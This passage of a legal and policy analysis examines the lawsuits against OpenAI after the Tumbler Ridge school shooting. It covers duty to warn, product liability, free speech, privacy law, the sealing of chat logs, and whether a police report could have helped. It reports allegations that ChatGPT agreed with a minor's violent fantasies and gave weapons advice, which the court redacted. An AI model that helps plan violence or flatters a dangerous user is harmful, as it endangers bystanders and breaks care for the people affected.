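The product liability claims avoid most of this because they concern ChatGPT's design. In product law, "failure to warn" normally means failing to tell users about a product's dangers. Warning Van Rootselaar that ChatGPT tends to agree with people would probably not have prevented any deaths.

If ChatGPT helped her plan the attack, the plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI made the danger worse, as the radio station did in *Weirum*. The general rule about protecting strangers would then help OpenAI much less. The company may cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died of drugs he had found through an online forum. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Corley, ruled that the forum's operator owed him no duty. But that operator provided neutral tools for people to talk to each other, whereas ChatGPT wrote its own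 replies.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is a better precedent for OpenAI. Two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that strict product liability did not cover the ideas and expression in a book, though it suggested the law might treat faulty software differently.

The plaintiffs therefore need to present ChatGPT as software that behaved dangerously, while OpenAI needs to present ChatGPT's replies as information. Both descriptions are accurate. The claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to agree with users sounds like a complaint about software, but calling one particular answer harmful sounds more like objecting to the information in a book.

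Congress could settle whether product liability law covers chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply that law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. OpenAI could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the law already covered chatbots. The plaintiffs could reply that legislators often write bills to remove doubt about what the law covers.

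Lior prefers claims about a duty to protect, partly because they focus on human oversight and don't require plaintiffs to prove what went wrong inside an AI model. Her approach makes the plaintiffs' evidence about the reviewers more useful, but the plaintiffs must also overcome the older limits on *Tarasoff*.

### The First Amendment defence

In the November 18 motion, OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI chatbots as it does books and video games. The comparison has some support in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors and refused to treat interactive entertainment as less worthy of protection.

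Courts have also rejected a similar lawsuit over a school shooting. After a 14-year-old killed three students at a Kentucky high school in 1997, the victims' families sued companies that had made or distributed violent games, a film and websites he had used. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It decided that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the attack and was concerned about the effect of such lawsuits on free speech.

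OpenAI's analogy leaves out an obvious difference, which is that a video game does not answer a player's questions about a real attack. Jay Edelson told reporters in September that the case was not about someone asking Google where to buy a gun. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," he said, according to Claims Journal (2026). His statement is an advocate's summary of an allegation.

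The First Amendment does not bar every lawsuit over speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and ChatGPT's reported refusals are evidence that the company tried not to help them. *Weirum* may help the plaintiffs more. The radio station's contest in that case was also speech, but the court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the danger it created.

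OpenAI's First Amendment defence against the Tumbler Ridge families is also at issue in a lawsuit over the Florida State shooting. The widow who brought that suit told a federal court in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument depends on treating the design and operation of ChatGPT as conduct, even though its output is words.

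The First Amendment is a much weaker defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police than to the claims about ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs could win the first claim even if everything ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar were protected, because they object to OpenAI's failure to alert the RCMP. OpenAI could reply that a duty to report would force it to speak and make users afraid to write freely. But American states already require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse, so such a duty is not automatically unconstitutional.

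### What other judges have ruled

The most relevant known ruling on chatbot speech came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Character.AI offers conversations with fictional characters. Bloomberg Government reported that the company argued the First Amendment barred all private tort claims, meaning lawsuits for injuries and other civil wrongs.

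Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could still raise a free-speech defence later.

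The ruling is of limited help to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because Corley does not have to follow a trial judge in Florida, and because Conway postponed deciding the free speech question. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on that question.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits in the same district as Corley, let *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal lawsuit over a murder-suicide, proceed. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss or pause it because of a similar case in state court, but he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victim a duty or whether ChatGPT's replies were protected speech.

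### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the usual defence for social media companies, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Published accounts of OpenAI's motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases do not mention it, so it is probably not one of the company's main arguments, though OpenAI could have raised it in the filings.

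Particle News reported that OpenAI had cited Section 230 before, in its November 2025 response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Section 230 fits chatbots badly because a user supplies the question but ChatGPT writes the answer. Using this defence could also undermine the comparison with books, because OpenAI would find it harder to call the replies someone else's content if it also says they are its own speech. The company could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did.

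Section 230 would probably not defeat the duty-to-warn claim. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew that two men were using it to find women to rape and had not warned her. The Ninth Circuit let her claim go ahead because a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anything its users had posted. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs likewise allege that OpenAI failed to warn.

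### Foreseeability and causation

Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, the plaintiffs would still have to show that violence was a foreseeable result of its failure to warn and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing the deaths.

A jury could find it enough that OpenAI could foresee that a user who had described gun violence for several days might shoot someone. OpenAI did not need to foresee the particular school or date. OpenAI would answer that many people write such things and very few act on them. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that threat assessors normally consider a person's psychiatric or criminal history and access to weapons. AI companies usually have only fragments of language.

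Courts have sometimes expected clinicians to seek more information about a patient. In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held a government hospital liable after its staff failed to obtain a violent patient's earlier records and he killed his partner. OpenAI had no similar right to see police or medical files. The plaintiffs could argue that this lack of access was a good reason to call the RCMP, but that argument again depends on OpenAI having had a duty to act.

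Causation works differently for the two sets of claims. For the failure to report, the plaintiffs must show that a call to the police in June 2025 would more likely than not have prevented the deaths. Showing that it would have given the police a chance to prevent them would probably not be enough. Whether a call would have prevented the deaths depends on what the RCMP could and would have done, which is a separate factual question.

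For the product claims, the plaintiffs must instead link ChatGPT's answers to Van Rootselaar's attack, so they could win even if a police visit would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI can argue that the shooter's decision to kill was an independent cause that ends its responsibility. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was unexpected. They are less likely to accept it when the duty was meant to prevent that kind of crime, because a duty to warn about violence would be pointless if violence always excused the failure to warn.

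Even if OpenAI is liable, it might not have to pay for all the harm. California lets juries divide responsibility for pain, grief-related losses and other noneconomic damages among everyone at fault, including people who are not in the lawsuit. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault for an assault to the attacker and 20 percent to the bar where it happened. If California law governs the damages, a jury deciding a negligence claim could assign most of the fault to the shooter. Each defendant would still generally be liable for the full economic losses, such as medical care.

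### What a ruling would decide

According to Proctor, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. If Corley accepts that argument first, she may never decide whether the company had a duty to warn.

If she rules that there was no duty to warn, the negligence claim about the missed referral would fail, but the product liability claims could continue. The ruling would mean that the law left the June 2025 decision to OpenAI's leaders, not that they made the right one. Legislators could change the law for future cases.

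A ruling for the plaintiffs would be limited too. If Corley denies the motion, she will have decided only that the alleged facts could support a duty. OpenAI could still win at trial by disproving those facts or by showing that reporting the shooter would have changed nothing. Corley would not have to set an industry-wide threshold for referring users to police, and she would have little reason to decide what a company owes the public when its software flags a user but nobody reads the conversations.

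Neither ruling would settle California law. State judges are handling a separate group of ChatGPT lawsuits and do not have to follow a federal judge's reading of *Tarasoff*. If the case reaches the Ninth Circuit, that court could ask the Supreme Court of California whether the duty it created for therapists in 1976 extends to a company whose staff have read a user's chatbot conversations.

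## Privacy law and the fight over the chat records

Privacy law would not have stopped OpenAI from calling the police about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The main Canadian and American privacy statutes all have exceptions for emergencies, and the Canadian ones also let companies report some offences. But none of these exceptions required OpenAI to report her. Since the attack, the company has cited privacy law to keep her conversations sealed.

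O'Leary did not blame the law for the June decision. She wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI would now refer the same account, so the company very likely did not think the law forbade it.

### What the statutes allow

Canada's federal privacy act for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), and British Columbia's equivalent is the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). Both normally require a company to have a person's consent before disclosing information about them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store electronic messages may disclose them.

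Canadian privacy law can apply to American companies. Regulators found that PIPEDA covers OpenAI, which is based in California, because the company has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, according to Goodmans' *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings and Guidance on OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had broken PIPA, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

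| Exception | Operative words | Main conditions | The first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, emergencies | "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual" | The company must tell the user in writing without delay | Arguable, because the attack did not seem imminent |
| PIPEDA, offences | A breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed" | Reasonable grounds to believe this | Weak, unless she had made a threat or a plan |
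| PIPA, safety | "compelling circumstances exist that affect the health or safety of any individual" | Reasonable grounds, and a notice mailed to the user's last known address | The best fit |
| PIPA, offences | "the making of a decision to undertake an investigation" | The information must concern an offence under Canadian law | Possible, if her messages suggested an offence |
| Stored Communications Act, emergencies | "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" | A good-faith belief that the emergency requires disclosure without delay | Arguable, and only through American authorities |

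The PIPA safety exception fits best because it does not mention an emergency or require the danger to be imminent. A 17-year-old describing gun violence over several days could reasonably count as a compelling circumstance. The exception also covers danger to "any individual," including the user, so OpenAI could have relied on it even if reviewers mainly feared she would hurt herself. The company's practice of not referring self-harm cases to the police was its own choice.

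How well the other exceptions fit depends on whose account of June 2025 is right. If reviewers found a credible threat to real people, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI could have defended a report under any of the emergency exceptions. If they found only disturbing scenarios, OpenAI would have had a harder time claiming an emergency. The offence exceptions would not have helped much either, since writing a violent story is usually legal. Uttering a death threat is a crime in Canada, but it is unclear whether a message to a chatbot would count.

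Even if OpenAI's version is right, calling the police carried little legal risk. A user who thought the company had disclosed too much could have complained to a privacy commissioner and perhaps sought damages. OpenAI could have answered that it acted in good faith to protect people, and that it had told users in its privacy policy that it might share their data for that purpose.

If OpenAI had used either Canadian safety exception to disclose Van Rootselaar's information, it would have had to tell her. Such a notice could alarm a dangerous person or reach her before the police did. The offence exceptions don't require notice, which gives companies a reason to describe a case as a possible crime instead of an emergency.

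The American act could have affected which police force OpenAI called. Its emergency exception covers disclosures to a "governmental entity," which the act defines as an American federal, state or local body, so it does not cover disclosures to the RCMP. OpenAI could have given the conversations to the FBI to pass on, as it later did in the Brazilian farmer's case. It could probably also have given the shooter's account details directly to the RCMP, because the act restricts those less than the content of messages.

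It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. Congress passed it in 1986 with services such as email in mind, where a company carries messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own software. If the act does not cover those messages, it could not have prevented a call to the RCMP, and even if it does, OpenAI could still have gone through the FBI in an emergency.

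### Permission without a duty

These exceptions allow a company to disclose information but do not require it to. Under privacy law, OpenAI was therefore free to call the police or not. Whether it had a duty to warn under negligence law is a separate question.

Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that financial institutions, unlike AI companies, must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing. She thinks letting AI companies set their own reporting thresholds will continue to favour inaction. The comparison with banks is useful but imperfect, because a bank reports transactions to a specialized agency, whereas a call about a violent user may send armed officers to someone's home.

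The company's choice matters because the police have few ways to find such conversations. Lee (2026) explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that Canadian police can demand that a company preserve data if they reasonably suspect an offence. To obtain the messages, they usually need a court order and reasonable grounds to believe there was an offence. The RCMP could hardly have met either test for conversations it did not know about.

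Lee also thinks there is a strong argument that the Canadian Charter protects chatbot conversations against unreasonable police searches, though she knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided this. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police generally need a judge's authorization before they use an internet company's records to identify a user. The police had asked for the information in that case, so a company that contacts them on its own initiative is in a different position.

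### The provincial commissioner's investigation

British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner enforces the province's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). After news reports linked ChatGPT to the shooting, the office asked OpenAI for information about its policies, its practices and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. OpenAI did not comply, according to the office's statement in Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to produce the information.

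OpenAI responded by asking the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully and reasonably. The commissioner's office (OIPC) announced the challenge in its *Newsroom* on October 27.

Noovo Info reported that the office is examining how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, such as details from people's conversations or from content they upload. The office wants to know whether that use was appropriate in the circumstances, including whether the replies might influence behaviour. Whether OpenAI should have called the police is not the main focus of the investigation.

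This is an unusual but sensible use of privacy law. Under PIPA, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. If Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health difficulties, and ChatGPT used those details to make its replies more appealing to her, the commissioner could ask whether that use was appropriate. Showing that ChatGPT did this would be harder, because a reply can sound personal without drawing on anything the user said earlier.

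Lee writes that the commissioner is reportedly also seeking OpenAI's records of its decision not to report the shooter. The office's description is less specific, but a request for the company's policies and practices could cover those records. If it does, the commissioner might learn who made the decision. But the commissioner could not find that OpenAI broke PIPA simply by failing to call the police, because PIPA did not require it to call them.

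### OpenAI's possible grounds

Published accounts of OpenAI's challenge do not give its grounds, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It could argue that PIPA does not apply to it, though the Clearview ruling makes that difficult. PIPA does not apply when PIPEDA governs the same use of information, so OpenAI could make the narrower argument that only the federal commissioner has authority over a service that operates across borders.

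OpenAI could also object to the scope of the order. Records about who approved the ban may have little to do with how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies. Some may contain confidential legal advice, since OpenAI's lawyers help set its standards for reporting users. The company also has reason to resist because anything it gives the commissioner could inform a public report while it is defending 41 lawsuits.

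These objections would more easily justify withholding some documents than withholding all of them. The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which the commissioner requested, are plainly relevant to the investigation, and OpenAI would need a strong argument about jurisdiction to refuse the request entirely.

### The earlier federal investigation

The federal privacy commissioner investigated OpenAI together with the regulators of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec. The investigation began in 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI was handling personal information without consent, Goodmans reported. It was not about Tumbler Ridge, but its findings came out on May 6, 2026, less than three months after the shooting. There is no public sign of a separate federal privacy investigation into how OpenAI handled Van Rootselaar's accounts.

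The regulators had more access to OpenAI in that case. They relied on extensive written submissions from its lawyers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of ChatGPT, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. OpenAI's refusal of the Tumbler Ridge request therefore differs from its earlier response to Canadian privacy regulators. The new request may be riskier for the company because it concerns a particular user and deaths over which people are suing.

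According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the joint investigation examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. It excluded later models, so its findings do not cover the GPT-4o design that the plaintiffs blame.

British Columbia's commissioner now appears to be acting without the other regulators. The law professor Scassa wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that joint investigations had worked quite well but that the approach had begun to falter in the OpenAI case. A single regulator can concentrate on one province's disaster but has fewer resources for a court fight with a large company.

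### The attempt to seal the conversations

In California, OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to seal thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. American federal courts normally let the public read documents filed in a lawsuit. A party that wants to seal material central to the dispute must give compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in seeing it.

OpenAI gave three reasons, and Judge Corley rejected all of them on December 3, as The Canadian Press reported:

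- **The RCMP's investigation.** OpenAI argued that the court should consider the continuing police investigation. Corley answered that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. According to Lee, the force took no position. This does not prove that publication would be harmless, but the police were in the best position to explain any harm and chose not to.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** Corley called OpenAI's reference to this law "vague." The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or public body from the province had asserted a privacy interest. The provincial government opposed sealing.
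- **The Stored Communications Act.** Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She did not have to decide that it never could, so another company might still succeed with a better argument.

Her answer on provincial privacy law is the least satisfying. Van Rootselaar and her mother are both dead, so neither could object. The province is suing OpenAI and has its own reasons to want the conversations published. PIPEDA protects a person's information for up to 20 years after death, so it still covers the shooter. But the act has an exception for court orders, and OpenAI apparently did not explain how any Canadian law would prevent an American court from opening its own records.

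Corley also found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. Follman's articles therefore helped the case for release, although he had obtained the material outside the court process.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to remove advice on making explosives and other weapons from the chat records they wanted to publish, and she agreed. They also asked her to redact potential sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because ChatGPT's alleged responses to a self-described minor's requests for violent sexual fantasies are part of a central issue in the lawsuits.

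Van Rootselaar had written about becoming notorious, and publishing her fantasies could give her the attention she wanted or encourage someone else. This was a better argument for some secrecy than the ones OpenAI reportedly made, but the court could reduce the risk by removing the worst passages. The argument would not have justified hiding ChatGPT's responses, which are what the plaintiffs are suing over.

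OpenAI's demand for secrecy also conflicted with its defence. The company claims that the plaintiffs quote selectively and that ChatGPT often refused the shooter's requests, but outsiders cannot test those claims without the full record. If the claims are true, releasing the conversations should help OpenAI.

### What remains closed

Corley set December 8 for the release of the filings, apart from the material about weapons and explosives. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), the plaintiffs were to file amended complaints that day with long quotations from the conversations. The two sides had until December 10 to discuss redactions to the complete logs and until December 17 to argue for keeping particular passages sealed, so the public may not get every message at once.

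Because the plaintiffs chose the quotations, an amended complaint can show that ChatGPT gave a particular answer, but not how often it gave similar ones or what it had refused a few messages earlier. Only the complete logs can show whether the worst exchanges were typical. They should also confirm or disprove Follman's report that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban while using her second account.

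The weapons passages will probably stay closed for good reason. But without them, the public cannot judge how useful ChatGPT's advice was or whether a basic web search would have produced the same information, which matters to the claim that the chatbot helped with the attack. The public will have to rely on descriptions from Corley and the lawyers, who can read the passages.

The sealing order does not open OpenAI's internal files, so the public could read the complete logs and still not learn how the company reached its June 2025 decision. The provincial commissioner may obtain some of those internal files if OpenAI loses in British Columbia, but would probably publish findings about them and keep most of the documents confidential.

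## Whether a police report could have prevented the shooting

Reporting Van Rootselaar to the RCMP in June 2025 would have given officers a real chance to stop her, but the public evidence does not show that they probably would have succeeded. Officers already knew her as a troubled teenager in a home with guns, some of which they had seized and later returned. To prevent the attack, a report would have had to reach those officers and lead them to do something that would still restrain her eight months later.

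### Getting the report to Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI knew the user was in Canada but has not said whether it knew her name. If it had sent police only her email and IP addresses, officers might have had to ask her internet provider who she was. Under the *Spencer* ruling, police normally need a judge's authorization for that, except in an emergency, and OpenAI had just concluded that the danger was not imminent.

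Tips can also get lost inside large agencies. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school, but staff never passed the warning to the bureau's Miami office. Cruz killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, the next month. A tip about Van Rootselaar might have had to pass through more than one agency, since OpenAI had no known contact at the RCMP and might have gone through the FBI.

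Discord, the chat service Van Rootselaar used to talk to Bryant, reported their conversations to the authorities shortly after the Tumbler Ridge attack, according to *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026). In a statement on Bryant's arrest, the RCMP (2026) said it had contacted the U.S. Department of Homeland Security within days of the attack, after receiving information from one of the platforms the shooter used.

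But by then eight people had died, and a report about one teenager's violent scenarios would have seemed far less urgent. The report probably would have arrived eventually, as OpenAI's later tip about the Brazilian farmer did, but perhaps not for weeks.

### What the police already knew

Police could have had trouble matching the report to the right person. The shooter's father said she never used his surname, Van Rootselaar, and went by Strang, a name her mother used. A search under one name might have missed records under the other. But in a town of 2,400 people, local officers could probably have identified her from an address, or even from a first name and an age.

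Police had gone to the shooter's home several times over her mental health, and she had been hospitalized more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. The Globe and Mail reported that she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George in 2023. The Canadian Press' *New details in extensive FBI account* (2026) reports that an FBI agent, Joseph Rico, swore in the complaint against Bryant that she was in an institution after setting fire to her room. She had also written online about trying to burn the house down after taking psychedelic mushrooms.

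Police last visited in spring 2025, over concerns that included self-harm. OpenAI banned the shooter's account that June, so a report could have reached officers within a few months of their last visit. This is one of the best reasons to think they would have taken a report seriously.

The RCMP also knew there had been guns in the home. It said in February that officers had seized firearms there under the Criminal Code at some point in the previous two years, and that the lawful owner had successfully petitioned for their return. It did not name the owner. Van Rootselaar's mother had a valid firearms licence. Van Rootselaar's own licence, a minor's permit for borrowing ordinary rifles and shotguns for approved purposes, had expired in 2024.

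Canadians do not have to register such guns, so officers would have had to ask or search to find out how many the family owned.

An officer who knew about the fire, the self-harm and the guns would have found her scenarios much more worrying than they seemed on their own.

### What officers could have done

Canadian police had several powers they could have used without charging her with a crime.

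| Power | What it requires | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Apprehension under the Mental Health Act | An officer is satisfied that someone who appears to have a mental disorder is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others | Until a doctor or nurse practitioner has examined the person |
| Involuntary admission to hospital | One medical certificate for the first 48 hours, and a second for a longer stay | Up to a month, renewable if the person still meets the criteria |
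| Seizure of guns under the Criminal Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that it is unsafe for the person to have them, and a warrant unless there is no time to get one | Police must apply to a court within 30 days to keep them |
| Emergency weapons-prohibition order | A judge agrees that it is unsafe for the person to have weapons | Up to 30 days |
| Longer prohibition order | A court hearing on the same question | Up to five years |
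| Peace bond, a court order to keep the peace | Reasonable grounds to fear that the person will commit a serious violent offence | Usually up to a year |

Under the Mental Health Act, officers can rely on "information received" as well as on what they see themselves, so they could have relied on a report from OpenAI. But a doctor would then have had to decide whether to keep the shooter in hospital. She was 17, and if she had calmly explained that she had been writing fiction, she might have gone home the same day.

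Removing the guns was more promising. The legal test is about safety and does not require a plan or a target. Officers had evidently thought the test was met when they previously seized guns from the home. Under a law Parliament passed in 2023, anyone can ask a judge for an emergency order to remove someone's guns, and need not tell that person first, so even a relative could have applied.

She apparently owned no guns herself, so prohibiting her from having weapons might not have been enough. A court that did so could also have restricted the guns of anyone who lived with her, but that required a second order against a relative who had done nothing wrong. Officers might instead have persuaded the family to store the guns somewhere else, but the owner had made the effort to get the seized guns back and might have refused.

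Police might also have done much less. In May 2023 the FBI passed tips about online threats of a school shooting to a sheriff's office in Georgia, where officers interviewed a 13-year-old boy and his father. The boy denied making the threats, the father said his son had no unsupervised access to his hunting guns, and the officers found no grounds for an arrest. Sixteen months later a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School, and prosecutors charged the same boy.

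### Whether the effects would have lasted until February

An emergency order made in June 2025 would have expired by the end of July. A hospital stay would probably have ended by the fall, unless doctors kept renewing it. Only a long prohibition order, a peace bond or the lasting removal of the guns would clearly still have been in place on February 10.

The date the RCMP returned the seized guns is therefore very important. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the family got them back "roughly a month" before the shooting. If the police already had the guns in June 2025, a report from OpenAI could have reached the force before it returned them. Officers could then have opposed the owner's petition with new evidence that someone in the home was fantasizing about mass murder, without needing to seize anything.

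The chats in the Bryant complaint suggest that Van Rootselaar's SKS, a semi-automatic rifle, was returned earlier, by December 2025. *New details in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting fuel calls to ban SKS* (Trinh, 2026) reports that she allegedly told Bryant that month that police had been rough with the rifle when they confiscated it and that it no longer shot straight. The FBI also alleges that about six months before the attack, in roughly August 2025, she told Bryant she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and was hiding them in her room. If so, there were guns in the home that summer, even if police were still holding others.

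The relative may have misremembered the date, or the police may have returned guns more than once. The RCMP has not published the dates. If all the seized guns had been returned before June 2025, officers would have had to seize them again from an owner who had already succeeded in getting them back.

### The dispute over the main weapon

Days after the attack, the RCMP said it was focusing on three firearms. Officers had found two at the school and a shotgun at the home. The RCMP said police had never seized the shotgun or the main gun used at the school.

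The Bryant complaint made that harder to accept. It includes chats in which Van Rootselaar allegedly spoke of carrying out her plan with an SKS that police had confiscated and then returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). In November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reported a more direct allegation, that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the shooting.

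The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. The RCMP's denial covered only two of the three guns. If the returned rifle was the other gun at the school, the police could have returned a gun used in the attack and still told the truth about the main one.

If the returned rifle was the main gun, the February statement was wrong. That could have been an honest mistake, because investigators were still trying to find out where two of the three guns came from. The December chat is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it shows only which gun she meant to use, two months before the shooting. But the FBI says Bryant told agents that she used some of the items she had described.

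Canadian authorities have declined to clarify this. *Secrecy and accountability 'can coexist'* (Bronskill, 2026) reported that five gun-control groups asked for the details in September, arguing that public discussion could help prevent another attack. RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme replied that the information would stay confidential during the investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details* (2026). In October, Public Safety Minister Anandasangaree said it would be "irresponsible" to name the guns, and the RCMP said its silence did not mean it had failed to find answers.

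The assessment could depend on whether police ever held the main weapon. If they did, a report from OpenAI might have given them a reason not to return it. If they never held it and it came from outside the home, taking every gun the family owned could still have left her with the one that did the most damage. Some evidence suggests she had access to other guns. A retired RCMP weapons officer identified a gun in photographs she allegedly sent Bryant in 2025 as a model that Canada had banned the year before.

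### What the case against James Bryant adds

Rico swears that Bryant met Van Rootselaar online about three years before the complaint and lost touch with her while she was in the institution. They then allegedly spoke every day in the six months before the attack. Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations in the complaint have not been proven.

Most of the alleged planning came after OpenAI's decision. In August 2025, about two months after the ban, Van Rootselaar and Bryant allegedly discussed possible targets, including large stores and a mall. Van Rootselaar said she would prefer not to attack a school but could see reasons to, and she sent Bryant a map of a college in Dawson Creek, a nearby city. According to the complaint, they exchanged messages about preparing and coordinating the attack itself between November 2025 and February 10, 2026. On January 6, Van Rootselaar allegedly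 asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant promised not to.

If this is accurate, police who visited in June would not have found the plan she carried out, because she had not made it yet. They might not have found any guns in her room either, since she allegedly described taking them from the safe later that summer.

But the allegations also make the June conversations look less like idle fiction. Follman reported that OpenAI closed one of her accounts over scenarios set at a famous mall. She had also made a Roblox game that simulated a mall shooting, and in August she allegedly told Bryant that a mall would suit her best. An early intervention could have interrupted this recurring idea, though the pattern is much easier to see now than it would have been in June 2025.

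A warning in the winter would have been far more useful than one in June. Prosecutors allege that Bryant knew what the shooter intended and told no one, though Associated Press' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) also reports that, according to authorities, Bryant tried at times to talk the shooter out of it. A call to the police in January could have named the school and described a teenager with hidden guns. No one at OpenAI is known to have had information that specific in June.

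W. Mike Herrington, who runs the FBI's Seattle office, said investigators do not know whether the shooter would have gone ahead without Bryant's help with the livestream. Prosecutors allege that the day before the attack, she told Bryant she did not want to do it unless she was certain someone would broadcast it. If she was still wavering then, a fairly small obstacle might have stopped her, including one the police could have put in place months earlier. But Herrington was explaining a prosecution and had reason to stress how much Bryant's help mattered.

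### How strong the province's claim is

British Columbia asserts that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, and the families' lawsuits depend on a similar claim. Their argument is good. The police knew the shooter, had recently been to her home and had already used their power to take guns away. She was a teenager without a firearms licence who, according to the FBI, did not know how to drive and relied on her family's guns. Keeping guns away from her might have been enough, without anyone having to predict the date or the school or lock her up for eight months.

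The best reason to doubt that a report would have prevented the shooting is that the authorities had already tried most of what it could have prompted. They had answered calls and taken guns away, and hospitals had treated the shooter, but she went home afterward and the guns were returned. A report from OpenAI would have added several days of violent writing to what the police knew, which is significant, but they already knew about a fire and self-harm and had not found a lasting solution.

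Someone can reasonably think that every step needed for a police report to prevent the shooting was likely and still doubt that the report would have saved anyone. Suppose the report had an 80 percent chance of reaching the right officers, and each later step was equally likely if the earlier ones succeeded: the officers would connect the report to the shooter's history, they would act, and the effects would last until February. The chance of all four is about 41 percent. Each would have to be about 84 percent likely for the overall chance to reach one half. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other ways the police could have succeeded, such as by alarming her mother enough to get rid of the guns.

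The claim that a police report could have prevented the shooting is therefore easy to defend, but it is much harder to show that a report probably would have prevented it, which is closer to what the plaintiffs must prove in court.

The province is also an interested party. The RCMP polices most of British Columbia under a contract with the provincial government, and provincial health authorities run its hospitals. Blaming OpenAI for not calling the police draws attention away from the police and hospitals. But the more the province's lawyers stress how much the police knew, the more a jury may wonder why the police returned the guns.

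### What could still settle the question

The RCMP's investigation is unlikely to provide a full answer soon. The province's public safety minister, Nina Krieger, said in May that it was in its final stages, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026). But in October the RCMP said investigators had reviewed more than 90 interview statements and were still analysing digital material and considering charges in Canada. The investigation also focuses on the crime, and the force has not said it is examining its own earlier dealings with the shooter.

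The coroner's inquest is better suited to this question. A jury can hear from officers and doctors under oath and recommend changes, although it cannot decide who is legally responsible. If the inquest examines the police visits and the return of the guns as well as AI, it could establish what officers knew in June 2025 and what they would normally have done with a report like this. There is no sign so far of a public inquiry or an independent review of how the RCMP handled the family's guns.

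The police lost an opportunity to prevent the shooting when OpenAI did not report the shooter, but present evidence does not show how good that opportunity was. It was probably substantial if the police still had the guns in June 2025, and smaller if they had already returned them. The RCMP must know which is true, and it could publish the dates without identifying the weapons.

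## How readily AI companies should report users

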